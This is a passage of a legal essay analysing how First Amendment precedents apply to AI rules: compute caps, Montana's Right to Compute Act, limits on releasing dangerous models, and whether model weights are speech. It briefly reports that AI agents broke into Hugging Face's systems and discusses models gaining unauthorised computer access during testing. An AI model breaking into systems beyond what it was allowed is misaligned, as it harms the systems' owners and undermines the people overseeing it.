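That complaint is weak as a First Amendment argument. The test in *Arcara* is whether a law singles out people engaged in expression, and data centres process payrolls and card payments as well as newspapers. The motive behind the law could cause more difficulty. WUSF's *DeSantis signs bill adding regulations for 'hyper-scale' AI data centers* (2026) quotes the Florida governor's remark that much of the power goes to "consumer-facing slop", which is an opinion about content. A court would probably ignore the remark under O'Brien's rule on motives, because the law itself allocates costs. But O'Connor's warning about pretext would apply if the regulator charged a data centre that generates videos more than one that serves hospitals.

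A legislature could instead forbid any single computation above 10^26 operations without a licence, whether it simulates the climate or trains a chatbot. That text is neutral, but Minnesota's exemption shows that a threshold can determine who a law burdens. If only 11 companies exceeded the threshold, all of them to train language models, they would compare themselves to the 11 publishers that paid Minnesota's ink tax. *Arcara* describes that tax as falling "almost exclusively" on newspapers, so the companies would want figures on who applies for licences.

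The government would still have the better argument. Laws on banks and refineries often apply only above a certain size. Minnesota's threshold was a problem because the tax already applied only to publishers, and the state could not explain why it helped small publishers but no other small businesses. A legislature can explain why very large computations worry it. A weather agency might one day need a licence too, so it is hard to say that such a law *inevitably* singles out speakers.

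A limit that applied only to training language models would most resemble the ink tax. Minnesota taxed ink used in publications but not ink used to print cereal boxes. Similarly, the limit would allow the same chips to perform the same number of operations for a weather forecast but not for a model that writes prose. Minnesota could not justify its tax by the need for revenue, because a general tax could have raised the money. For the same reason, the government could not justify the language-model limit by a shortage of electricity, since a general limit on computing would also reduce demand. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court used a ban on magazines buying ink as an example of a law that burdens speech.

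*Minneapolis Star* does allow special treatment when a special characteristic of the press justifies it, and in the 1994 cable case the Supreme Court found such a characteristic in cable companies' control of the line into the home. The government could argue that language models have one too, because they can write code and operate software, and models of this kind carried out the break-in at Hugging Face. But a legislature worried about hacking should regulate the ability to hack, because a limit on language models would cover a harmless translation model and miss a dangerous model that had learned from something other than text.

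The government could also argue that developers are not expressing themselves when they train models. If that is right, the ink tax case is irrelevant. The Supreme Court avoided a similar question in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) by assuming, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied.

The training cap lies between the last two limits because it covers training on any kind of data but not a simulation of the same size. Under the O'Brien test, its drafters would want to narrow the cap so that it burdens as few harmless runs as possible, but each narrowing towards language models makes it look more like a special tax on ink. Extending the cap to all computations above 10^26 operations would probably add few licence applicants, and it would make it much harder to prove that the cap singles out speakers.

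### A constitutional right to compute

Some people think the First Amendment protects computation more generally. *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?*, a 2023 opinion essay in Scientific American, imagines a government ban on training or using AI models above a certain size. Defenders of the ban would call its effect on artists incidental, but the essay argues that less expression would be one of the ban's main consequences, because generative models are meant to produce prose, images, music and video. The essay also cites the lawsuits over works produced with AI as evidence that those works have expressive value.

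The essay accepts that some computation falls outside the First Amendment. In its example, writing the software for a driverless car can be expressive, but running that software to steer through traffic is purely functional. The distinction is sensible, and it rules out a right to compute as such. A right that covered every calculation would also protect a program that guesses passwords. A court would have to ask in each case what the computation was for, which is close to what courts already ask.

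*Arcara* is another problem for the counterargument, which starts from how much expression a law prevents. The majority refused to start there and applied no First Amendment scrutiny, even though the order the district attorney sought would have stopped all bookselling at the shop for a year. An artist would have to show that the cap applies to expressive conduct or inevitably singles out speakers, not just that it makes art harder to produce. A limit on training new models also leaves artists free to use existing ones, so they have a much better case against a ban on use. Disputes over who owns a generated picture may show that the picture is expressive, but they don't show that everything needed to make it is. A state can regulate the chemicals used to develop photographs, for example, even though photographs are expressive.

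A narrower claim, which requires no new right, is more likely to succeed. If the government limits computation only when its product is expressive, *Minneapolis Star* already protects the speaker, and *Buckley* helps explain why calling the restricted input "conduct" does not settle whether the speaker is protected.

### The Montana statute and its imitators

In April 2025 Montana became the first state to enact a right to compute. The right is statutory, and no court has read it into the First Amendment. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires government restrictions on owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026), NetChoice's testimony in support of a similar bill, describes this standard as strict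 scrutiny. A challenger may therefore get strict scrutiny under the Montana act for a rule that would receive no First Amendment scrutiny under *Arcara*.

The act defines its terms very broadly. Computational resources include any tool, "digital, analog, existing, or some other form", that helps with computation or with storing and sending information. Government actions include permits, conditions and tests, so a Montana agency that adopted the training cap or the testing duty could expect a challenge. The act lists compelling interests that include preventing fraud and abating nuisances from data-centre buildings. Catastrophic misuse of AI isn't on the list, but the list isn't exhaustive, and the preamble acknowledges warnings from industry leaders that some uses of powerful computers may endanger public safety.

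The act's reach could be much narrower because of the phrase it uses about restrictions on computing, "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". The phrase could be a declaration that every such restriction infringes those rights. It could also be a condition, so that only restrictions that do infringe them have to pass the test. A developer would then have to prove infringement first, which is hard to do under the First Amendment. The comma before "which" supports the first reading, which favours the developer, but a city defending its ordinance would argue for the second.

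The act binds the state government, counties and towns, but not the federal government. It expressly leaves federal law alone, so a training cap enacted by Congress would still apply in Montana. Because the act is an ordinary statute, a later legislature could pass a contrary one. The legislature tried to strengthen the right by basing it on the state constitution's guarantees of property and expression, but judges decide whether those guarantees include it. For now, the act probably matters most to local officials and state agencies.

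The law also has a modest safety rule, which requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure to develop a risk-management policy if the system makes or substantially influences consequential decisions. The bill originally required shutdown capabilities, but the legislature removed that requirement from the final text. The Michigan-based Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* still incorrectly credits the law with a shutdown mechanism.

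The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills for state legislators, now promotes a right-to-compute bill. R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* calls it essentially identical to Montana's law. ALEC says the approach shifts the burden of proof from the citizen to the government. According to Gizmodo's *Right to compute laws are spreading across the US*, critics warn that large companies could benefit most, because state and local governments would find it harder to regulate their AI projects.

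The bills have made little progress in other states. Ohio's HB 392, introduced in 2025, had received four committee hearings by early 2026, according to the Mackinac Center, and South Carolina's bill had gone to a committee. News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* reported in November that the chair of the Ohio House's technology committee thought none of the committee's eight AI bills was ready for a vote ahead of a mid-December deadline.

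New Hampshire came closest to following Montana. A House committee backed HB 1124 by 15 votes to 0, and the full House passed it in March 2026 (New Hampshire General Court, *relative to the right to compute*, 2026). The Senate sent the bill to interim study in May, and it did not become law. In September, Republicans in the state said they would pursue a moratorium on AI data centres (Matherly, *In policy shift, Republicans say they’ll pursue a moratorium*, 2026). A law like Montana's would have required the state to show that such a moratorium was demonstrably necessary.

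## Rules aimed at side effects, 1976–2015, and limits on release

A legislature can limit compute without mentioning anything a model writes. The release rule is harder to draft that way, because it applies only to models that give substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. If a model's output is speech, a rule that depends on the subject of the output looks content-based. The government might answer with the secondary effects doctrine, which the Supreme Court developed in disputes over pornographic cinemas. Under this doctrine, a law that singles out a kind of speech may still count as content-neutral if it targets a side effect of that speech, such as street crime or falling property values.

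### Two cities and their cinemas

In 1972 Detroit amended its ten-year-old Anti-Skid Row Ordinance to cover adult cinemas. An adult cinema now needed a special waiver to operate within 1,000 feet of any two other businesses on the city's list of "regulated uses", or within 500 feet of a residential area. According to MTSU's *Young v. American Mini Theatres*, the operators of the Nortown and the Pussy Cat objected that the city had singled out adult businesses.

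In *Young v. American Mini Theatres, Inc.* (1976), five U.S. Supreme Court justices upheld Detroit's ordinance on adult cinemas but did not agree on why. Four said the city wanted to protect its neighbourhoods, not to stop offensive speech. They also thought society had less interest in protecting explicit films than political debate. Justice Powell, the fifth, thought the city had treated some cinemas differently because they affected their surroundings differently. He wrote that if Detroit had wanted to restrict their message, it would have tried to close them or limit their number.

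Renton, a city of about 32,000 people just south of Seattle, had no adult cinemas when its mayor suggested regulating them in 1980. The council required them to be at least 1,000 feet from any home, residential zone, church or park, and at least a mile from any school, though it later reduced the school distance to 1,000 feet. Playtime Theatres bought two downtown cinemas inside the prohibited area and sued. The ordinance left open 520 acres, a little over 5 percent of the city's land. The company said that other businesses already occupied part of those acres and that practically none of the undeveloped land was for sale.

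The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Renton by seven votes to two in *Renton v. Playtime Theatres, Inc.* (1986). Justice Rehnquist admitted that the ordinance was not neatly content-based or content-neutral, since it treated cinemas differently according to their films. But he called it content-neutral because the city could justify it without referring to what the films showed. The company had to compete for land like any other business, and the First Amendment did not entitle it to a bargain price. Renton had done no study of its own, but it could rely on Seattle's experience if it reasonably believed that evidence was relevant.

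Justice Brennan, dissenting, noted that the ordinance did not restrict adult bookshops, massage parlours or bars. The majority replied that no other adult business was in Renton or planning to come. Brennan answered that the same had been true of adult cinemas. He also pointed out that the council had added its explanation only after the company sued, and that some of its findings, including one about "the community standard of morality", merely expressed dislike of pornography. His suspicion that the council objected to the films themselves seems reasonable on these facts, and it explains why later justices tried to limit the doctrine.

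### Harm that depends on an audience

A 1938 District of Columbia law banned signs within 500 feet of a foreign embassy if they tended to bring the foreign government into "public odium" or "public disrepute". Michael Boos and Bridget Brooker wanted to stand outside the Soviet embassy with signs reading "RELEASE SAKHAROV" and "SOLIDARITY". The District argued that its law, like Renton's, addressed a secondary effect, the harm to diplomats' dignity, which international law required the United States to prevent.

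The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the ban on signs in *Boos v. Barry* (1988). Justice O'Connor explained that crime near an adult cinema has nothing to do with the film's content, whereas a diplomat takes offence at what a sign says. She added that if Renton had wanted to protect viewers from psychological damage caused by the films, its ordinance would have been content-based too. That part of her opinion did not have a majority, but Justices Brennan and Marshall agreed in a separate opinion that listeners' reactions are not secondary effects.

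*Boos* suggests sorting the harms that a released model might cause by whether they would still happen if nobody could understand the model's output.

A limit on releasing a model would target a secondary effect if the model itself attacks other systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. A user who tells a model to attack a hospital's network doesn't need to learn how the attack works. The government may not need the secondary-effects doctrine to ban the attack itself, because breaking into a server is non-expressive conduct, and under *Arcara* a law against it usually receives no First Amendment scrutiny. But a limit on release applies earlier, to the developer who makes the model available, and the developer may claim that releasing it is expression. The government could then fall back on *Renton* and argue that the limit addresses what the model does to computers, not what it tells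 people.

Brennan would have limited even that fallback, suggesting in *Boos* that, at a minimum, *Renton* should apply only where the government cannot regulate the secondary effect directly. Hacking is already a crime, so a developer would argue that the government should prosecute hackers. But a criminal penalty does not deter a software agent, and the person who started it may live abroad or be impossible to identify.

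Harm from information that a user acts on is much harder to classify. Suppose a user follows a model's instructions for making a pathogen more infectious. The government can say that it is concerned about the people who fall ill, who never read the instructions, just as Renton was concerned about the people who lived near a cinema and never saw the films. It can add that O'Connor was writing about emotional reactions, such as a diplomat's hurt pride, and that following a laboratory protocol is not one.

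The developer has the better argument, though. The user cannot make the pathogen without understanding what the model wrote, so the danger comes from the content, unlike pickpocketing outside a cinema, which does not depend on the film's plot. As with a training cap justified by the same fear, *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* points to a test stricter than intermediate scrutiny. An important exception is a hacking program that the model writes and the user runs without reading. The harm then resembles an attack by the model itself more than it resembles instruction.

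*Boos* largely rules out the secondary-effects doctrine for harm from persuasion, which happens only because people believe what they read. In *R.A.V. v. St. Paul* (1992), a majority of the Supreme Court likewise rejected the argument that a city's ban on symbols that arouse anger over race and similar matters was aimed at secondary effects. The release rule does not mention persuasion, and its drafters should avoid adding it. If they do, they should put it in a separate clause so that a court can strike down that clause and keep the one on cyberattacks.

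### Moving speech and removing it

Los Angeles studied its adult businesses in 1977. Hollywood had the largest concentration of them, and police figures showed that from 1965 to 1975 robberies had grown three times faster there, and prostitution 15 times faster, than in the city as a whole. So the city ordered adult businesses to stay 1,000 feet apart. It later realised that several could still share one building, and banned that in 1983. Two shops that sold explicit videos and also charged customers to watch them in booths challenged the 1983 rule. Lower courts ruled for the shops, and the court of appeals objected that the study had looked at clusters of separate shops, not at shops that combined two businesses.

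In *City of Los Angeles v. Alameda Books* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed and let the city continue defending its rule. Justice O'Connor wrote for four justices that a city must support its own theory but need not disprove every other explanation of the data. Justice Kennedy, the fifth vote, agreed that a city needs very little evidence at the outset, but he thought O'Connor had failed to consider how the rule would affect speech. He called the content neutrality of such laws a fiction. In his view, they deserve intermediate scrutiny only if they are likely to reduce side effects greatly while barely reducing speech.

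In Kennedy's example, two adjoining shops together attract 100 customers a day. After the city separates them, each attracts 49, so the total audience falls by 2 percent. If thieves gather only where there are about 100 potential victims in one place, the crime might disappear. Kennedy wrote that a city may not reduce side effects "by reducing speech in the same proportion". O'Connor called this unobjectionable because it restated the existing rule that this kind of intermediate scrutiny applies to limits on time, place and manner, not to bans.

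The release rule, as written, is a ban. A developer could still release the model after removing the dangerous ability, but this is a weaker alternative than Renton's cinemas had, since they could show the same films on the other side of town.

The government has two options that look more like zoning, because they limit who can use a model, or when, without changing the model. In a staged release, the developer gives the model first to people who can prepare for its misuse, such as the security teams of hospitals and banks, and to everyone else later. With vetted access, anyone can apply to use the model, and the developer checks who they are and why they need its dangerous functions.

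To illustrate Kennedy's comparison with invented figures, suppose that a million people want to use a model lawfully and 500 want to use it for attacks.

| Rule | Lawful users who get access | Attackers who get access | Reduction in lawful use | Reduction in attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 1,000,000 | 500 | 0% | 0% |
| High licence fee | 500,000 | 250 | 50% | 50% |
| Vetted access | 980,000 | 100 | 2% | 80% |
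| Complete ban | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The ban prevents the most attacks, but it fails Kennedy's test because it removes lawful use in the same proportion. The licence fee fails for the same reason. Vetted access passes if the government can show that the checks stop most attackers and few other people. A staged release delays use. If people would use a model for two years before something better replaced it, keeping it from the general public for 60 days would remove about 8 percent of that time.

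These rules suit cyberattacks better than biological weapons. Security teams can repair software in 60 days, but nobody can vaccinate a population that quickly. In Kennedy's example, it also takes a crowd to cause the side effect, whereas a single attacker might be enough to start an epidemic. If so, the 100 attackers in the table who pass the checks are far too many, and the government may conclude that only a ban would be enough. It would then have to defend the ban under strict scrutiny, which is difficult but not hopeless, because the facts that make vetted access inadequate would also help prove that no less restrictive alternative exists.

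Developers who publish their weights can object that a vetting requirement is a ban on publication, because nobody can check a model's users once anyone can download it. The government would reply that the developer can still reach the public through an online service, and that *Renton* does not entitle a speaker to the cheapest or most convenient site. That may satisfy a company that sells answers. But a researcher cannot examine or modify the weights through an online service, so the service does not give that researcher the kind of alternative that the 520 acres gave theaters in *Renton*.

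*Renton* would make it easier for the government to supply evidence, because a state could rely on another state's tests or on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack instead of commissioning its own. But that attack took place before release, so it does not show how many members of the public would misuse such agents or how many lawful users the vetting would turn away.

### Whether the doctrine extends to AI

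The side-effects doctrine may not extend to AI, or to anything else beyond adult cinemas and bookshops. In *Renton* the Court described its approach as applying "at least" to businesses that sell sexually explicit material, and it showed respect for a city's power over land throughout the opinion. A later ruling on road signs made any extension more doubtful.

Gilbert, Arizona, had different rules for different kinds of signs. A sign expressing an idea could be up to 20 square feet and stay up indefinitely. A sign directing people to a church service could be at most six square feet, could go up no more than 12 hours before the service, and had to come down within an hour afterwards. The Good News Community Church, which owned no building and met in schools and other places, put its signs up on Saturday mornings, and the town cited it twice for breaking the rules.

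In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the church. Justice Thomas, writing for six of them, held that a law that distinguishes between subjects on its face must pass strict scrutiny even if its purpose is innocent, because a later official might use it to punish speech he dislikes. That is hard to reconcile with *Renton*, where the ordinance survived because its purpose was innocent. Thomas did not mention *Renton*, but Justice Kagan, in a separate opinion for three justices, cited it as an example of the Court relaxing strict scrutiny where there was no realistic risk that officials were suppressing ideas.

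The law has been unsettled since then. Jacobs (2017) observes in *Making Sense of Secondary Effects Analysis after Reed v. Town of Gilbert* that the Supreme Court has never explained why these laws escape strict scrutiny. The Fifth Circuit (2023), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, still treated the doctrine as good law for sexually oriented businesses. Albright, Murray and colleagues (2024) asked the Supreme Court in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* whether the doctrine survives. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Cert Petition in Georgia Adult-Entertainment Tax Case* (2025), written for clubs challenging a tax on nude dancing, asked the Court to overrule *Renton* or confine it, perhaps to zoning. The petition notes that the Court has used similar reasoning outside adult entertainment, such as to uphold a buffer zone around abortion clinics. It also argues that little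 of *Reed* would remain if naming a side effect were always enough, which seems right.

The wording of the release rule therefore matters. "Substantial help with biological weapons" names a subject, and *Reed* also treats a definition based on the function or purpose of speech as content-based. The part of the rule on cyberattacks is easier to fix. It could apply to any model that, in testing, gains access to a computer without permission, which is an event that can be defined without reference to the text the model produces. Evaluators might have to read the model's output to establish what happened, but the U.S. Supreme Court held in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022) that a rule on signs can be content-neutral even if an official must read a sign to apply it, provided that the rule does not single out a subject.

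Drafters can fix a biology rule in a similar way if the model operates laboratory equipment, because the test can record what the equipment made. If the model only gives advice, they can hardly avoid naming the subject of that advice. The government should then prepare for strict scrutiny from the start, with evidence that the advice adds substantially to what a determined person could already find in a library and that limiting access to vetted users would not be enough.

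## Rulings on computer code, 1996–2001, and rules on model weights

A court has to decide whether publishing a file of weights is speech before it chooses a test for the release rule. The nearest precedents concern computer code, which a programmer can read and a machine can run. Most of them arose from disputes over encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. The American government restricted exports of this software because it feared that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide messages the government wanted to intercept.

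### A book and a diskette

In 1994 Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code for several encryption methods. Source code is program text written in a language, such as C, that trained people can read. The department decided that its controls did not cover the book. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same source code, and the department classified it as a munition, a category that also included tanks and body armour.

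Congress had barred courts from reviewing that classification, but Karn could still bring constitutional claims. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Richey rejected them, holding that the export rule was content-neutral and passed the O'Brien test. The distinction between book and diskette makes more sense if the government was regulating use. Anyone abroad could type in the code from the book, but a diskette saved the typing, and Karn's own application offered the diskette to people who wanted to build encryption into their products. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after the government had changed its rules.

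### Snuffle and its readers

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein designed an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper and in less than four pages of source code, and later rewrote the code as English instructions. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish any of these, but dropped its claim to the paper after he sued. The Commerce Department took over the encryption export rules in 1996. Under its rules, posting encryption code on the internet counted as an export because foreigners could download it, but printing the code in a book usually did not.

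In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel struck down the export licensing rules by two votes to one. The government argued that it was regulating only what the code did. Judge Fletcher answered that a computer can't run source code until a program called a compiler translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a processor executes. Programmers write source code partly for each other. Bernstein's code could not encrypt anything, because he had left out an essential component, the hash function. The export rules did not cover hash functions, and he wanted to show how absurd that was by building an encryption system around one.

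Fletcher also rejected the argument that any function, however slight, cancels a text's protection. She remarked that, on that theory, the Supreme Court should have begun O'Brien's case by asking whether the burning draft card kept him warm. She found the licensing rules to be an invalid prior restraint because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion. She did not hold that all software is expressive, and she gave no opinion on object code. Judge Nelson, dissenting, compared encryption code to a building tool. He reasoned that most people obtained it to keep their messages secret, not to discuss cryptography. He would still have let Bernstein challenge the rules as applied to his own academic work.

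Chief Judge Hug withdrew Fletcher's opinion less than five months after it was issued so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, 1999). The government then loosened its rules, and in April 2000 the Ninth Circuit sent the case back to the trial court without rehearing it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Fletcher's opinion therefore has no legal force, though people cite the case as proof that code is speech and other judges have found its reasoning useful.

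Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The Commerce Department told him that its rules covered four of his five programs. A trial judge held that the code's function overshadowed its expression, but the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Writing for the court, Chief Judge Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate, and held that the First Amendment protects it. He wrote that courts should consider the code's function later, when they examine the government's reasons under intermediate scrutiny. The evidence did not settle whether national security justified the restriction, and the government had just amended its rules again, so the court sent the case back without deciding whether Junger could post his programs.

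### Trading signals and locked films

The Second Circuit, which covers New York, decided two cases about software that people used without reading the code. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), customers fed currency prices into a program called Recurrence, which told them when to buy or sell futures contracts. The sellers had not registered as commodity trading advisers, as federal law required, and they argued that the requirement restrained their speech. But they had told customers to follow the signals "with no second-guessing". The court held that signals used in that way were not protected speech, even though they were in words. Judge Newman explained in *Universal City Studios Inc. v. Corley* (2001) that the signals might well have been speech to a customer who treated them as advice to think over. The regulator could still require registration for the mechanical use the sellers intended.

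*Vartuli* applies well to an AI agent that sends commands directly to a trading system or a web server. It gives much less support to a government that wants to regulate a chatbot, because most people who ask a chatbot for advice at least consider the answer.

*Corley* concerned DeCSS, a program that unscrambled DVDs. Film studios scrambled their discs with a system called CSS so that only licensed players could show them. In 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online worked out how a licensed player unscrambled the discs. Johansen then wrote DeCSS to do the same, apparently as a step towards playing DVDs on computers that ran Linux. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, put an article about DeCSS on its website and attached the program in source code and object code. He said that leaving it out would have been like printing a story about a picture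 without the picture. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbade people to distribute technology designed mainly to break such protections, and eight studios obtained an injunction against Corley.

The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, accepted that code is expressive. But he said that its expressiveness does not protect what it does, just as a political motive does not protect an assassin. Open Casebook's *Code As Speech* reproduces the passage.

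The Second Circuit upheld the injunction. Richey had only assumed that Karn's code was speech, but Newman held that programs can be speech, including object code, which experienced programmers can read. He distinguished programs from recipes because a cook must understand a recipe and act on it before it produces anything, while a computer runs a program at a click. The Act applied to DeCSS because of what the program made a computer do, so the ban was content-neutral. Newman compared it to a ban on selling skeleton keys that open jail cells, even if some of the keys have a slogan on them.

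The ban therefore had to pass only intermediate scrutiny, and it did. The government had a substantial interest in preventing unauthorised access to films, and Corley had suggested no milder restriction that would stop the program from spreading instantly around the world. Hundreds of other websites had posted DeCSS, and there was only indirect evidence that it had led to piracy. Kaplan had thought it rational to assume that people would use such a program once it was available.

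The injunction also barred Corley from knowingly linking to sites that offered DeCSS. Kaplan worried that liability for every link would frighten website owners, so he required proof that the person knew the program was there, knew that offering it was illegal, and made the link in order to spread it. Newman upheld the linking ban without deciding whether the First Amendment requires that much proof. A rule on releasing model weights would need a similar limit if it covered links. Otherwise, a journalist could break the law by linking to a site that hosts thousands of models if one of them was forbidden.

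*Junger* and *Corley* are compatible because the First Amendment can cover code and the government can still regulate the code's function, if the regulation passes intermediate scrutiny. *Bernstein* is consistent with both, because the panel objected to the officials' discretion and did not decide which test a better-drafted rule would have to pass.

### Files for printing guns

A 2026 ruling makes it harder to reach intermediate scrutiny. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns, including a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give anyone in the state, except a registered or licensed gun manufacturer, files that could be used to program a printer to make a gun. The company argued that all code is speech.

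Judge Krause, in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), rejected that argument for the Third Circuit. She held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code that has no expressive purpose or use. A challenger must show that the use the law restricts communicates ideas. The court will look at:

- the technical nature of the code;
- how people use it;
- who is communicating with whom;
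- the purpose for which it operates; and
- what, if anything, it communicates.

The company lost because it had not supplied these facts. Its complaint mentioned "files concerning" the Liberator without explaining which of them could run a printer or what a reader could learn from them. The trial judge had offered the company a chance to add these details, but it declined.

Commentators have read the ruling in opposite ways. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*, from a gun-control group that supported New Jersey in court, presents it as confirming that states may restrict these files. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) emphasises that technology companies now have a better chance of protecting their code. Everytown's reading goes too far, because Krause never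 decided whether the gun files were speech. Bloomberg is right that the Third Circuit had not previously held that code can be covered by the First Amendment, but companies gain little from that if they have to prove that each file is expressive.

The Third Circuit refused in April to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to review it, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code. Their argument has some merit, because Junger's case in Ohio required only that source code can convey ideas, while in New Jersey he would have had to show that his own code did. As a professor who wrote programs for teaching, he could probably have shown this.

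### Weights compared with code

Harold Abelson, a computer scientist at MIT, used a method for finding square roots to show the court in Bernstein's case what a reader can learn from source code. The method starts with a guess, divides the number by it, and averages the result with the guess. That average becomes the next guess, and the steps repeat. For the number 10, a first guess of 3 leads to 3.167 and then to 3.1623, which is correct to four decimal places. A programmer can learn this method by reading a few lines of source code.

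If someone instead trains a small neural network on a million numbers and their square roots, the network may give nearly the same answers, but its file of weights would be a list of numbers such as 0.217, −1.084 and 0.553. A programmer could study the whole list without learning how to find a square root.

| | Source code | Object code | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | A programmer | A compiler, from source code | A training program, from data |
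| Who can read it | People who know the language | Some experts, with difficulty | Nobody directly, though researchers can analyse it with other software |
| What it does when run | Nothing until another program translates it | Directs the processor | Nothing alone; another program uses it to turn inputs into outputs |

Most of the table favours the conduct argument, but a developer could use the last row to reply that weights are only data, in the sense that they don't direct a processor. Defense Distributed made a similar claim when it called its files "mere information stores" that do not execute themselves. The developer's argument is unlikely to succeed under Krause's test, because the test depends heavily on how people use a file, and most people who download weights want to run the model.

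The developer's better reply is that an unreadable file can still carry speech. A digital recording of a song is also a long list of numbers that nobody can read, and a ban on distributing it would restrict speech. The government would answer that a musician chose the song before anyone played it, whereas weights contain no finished message and produce different text for different users. That difference is real, but the government would have to rely on it, because showing that people can't read the weights would not be enough to win.

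### Whether weights inform anyone

In 2024, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and others relied on the code cases to warn the Commerce Department that export controls on weights could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, replied that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights serve mainly to make a machine act. Even a skilled engineer can't understand a model by reading its weights. He added that courts have avoided treating object code as protected expression, but that overlooks *Corley*, where Newman relied on undisputed evidence that programmers read object code. A court could also want evidence about who reads weights and how. Bernstein won partly because he submitted statements from many experts and the government submitted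 nothing to rebut them.

One reply to Rozenshtein is that weights are information, and that the First Amendment protects even dry scientific data. He accepts that weights resemble a compressed version of the training data, and that the raw output of a seismograph is equally hard to read. But he argues that people mainly use weights to run a model, not to learn about the world. Krause supports him by noting that courts have treated aeronautical charts as products, like a compass, even though they are full of information. She also points to *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), in which the Supreme Court protected the delivery of a taped telephone call because it was meant to let the recipient hear what the speakers had said. Someone who delivers weights, by contrast, usually wants the recipient to use the model.

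Interpretability research weakens the claim that model weights express nothing to anyone. Researchers feed a model many inputs, record which patterns of internal activity respond, and then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see how the model's behaviour changes. They have linked some of these patterns to recognisable concepts, so the weights contain information that people can recover.

But a person can learn from an object without the object being a message. Rozenshtein quotes the law professor Orin Kerr, who criticised *Junger* on this ground soon after the decision. Kerr wrote that the best way to learn how a new padlock works is to take one apart, and that the most instructive lesson in how to rob a bank is to rob one. A biologist learns a great deal from a sample of a virus. Interpretability researchers treat weights much more like the padlock or the virus than like a text. Kerr's objection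 seems right, though a court bound by *Junger* might not be free to accept it. The argument could also change if researchers could translate weights into something as readable as source code. A developer could then say, as Bernstein did of his code, that it publishes them partly for readers.

Publishing weights also serves research more directly, since outsiders can retrain a model, look for flaws and check its developer's claims. A passage in Fletcher's withdrawn opinion best supports this argument. Cryptographers share source code partly so that colleagues can compile it and attack the working system, which she counted as a form of peer review. A researcher who finds a hidden defect in a model and publishes a paper with the weights attached, so that others can reproduce the result, is doing something that resembles what Bernstein did. A company that posts weights so that customers can build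 products has a much weaker claim, because selling microscopes also serves research and isn't considered speech.

A court could therefore treat the same file as speech when the researcher publishes it and as a product when the company does. The court would still review limits on the researcher under intermediate scrutiny, and Corley lost under that standard even though he had attached DeCSS to an article as evidence. A legislature could avoid much of this dispute by letting qualified researchers exchange weights, similar to the 1998 copyright act's exception for some encryption research.

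### Stopping theft and stopping publication

The security duty is the easiest of the five example rules to defend as a regulation of conduct. A thief who copies the weights does not convey the developer's message, and preventing the theft does not stop the developer from saying anything. Newman compared the scrambling on a DVD to a lock on a homeowner's door. Securing the weights costs the developer money, but under *Arcara* a financial burden on non-expressive conduct does not trigger First Amendment scrutiny.

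The ink tax is a weak comparison, although a developer might cite it because the duty applies only to companies that train AI models. Banks and hospitals also have legal duties to protect their files, and a legislature can explain why stolen weights are dangerous, while Minnesota had no comparable explanation for its special tax on ink. Even a court that considered all weights to be speech would have trouble finding anything the duty stopped the developer from saying.

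A law that required developers to keep every copy of their weights secure at all times would forbid publication, because nobody can secure a file that strangers have downloaded. A law that barred developers from sharing weights with outside researchers would cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Drafters can avoid both by prohibiting only unauthorised access and letting the developer decide whom to authorise, including everyone. A developer could then escape the security duty by publishing the weights, so a government that wants to keep dangerous weights out of circulation also needs a rule on release.

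A ban on voluntarily publishing weights is much harder to defend as a regulation of conduct, because it stops a developer from giving a file to people who want it. *Corley* is the government's best precedent, and it binds federal trial courts in New York, where the RAISE Act applies. A model that breaks into computer networks by itself resembles the skeleton key to which the *Corley* court compared DeCSS. Weights also spread like DeCSS, since everyone who has a copy can make more. The comparison is closest for small models, because fewer people have the chips to run a very large one.

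But the copyright act covered only tools that were designed or marketed mainly for breaking protections, or that had little other commercial use. DeCSS only decrypted DVDs, while a general-purpose model can help with hacking and also with translation, programming and homework, so a ban on publishing the model prevents far more lawful activity. The government would need to explain why the developer could not remove the hacking ability and publish the rest or, if removal is impossible, why nothing short of a ban would work.

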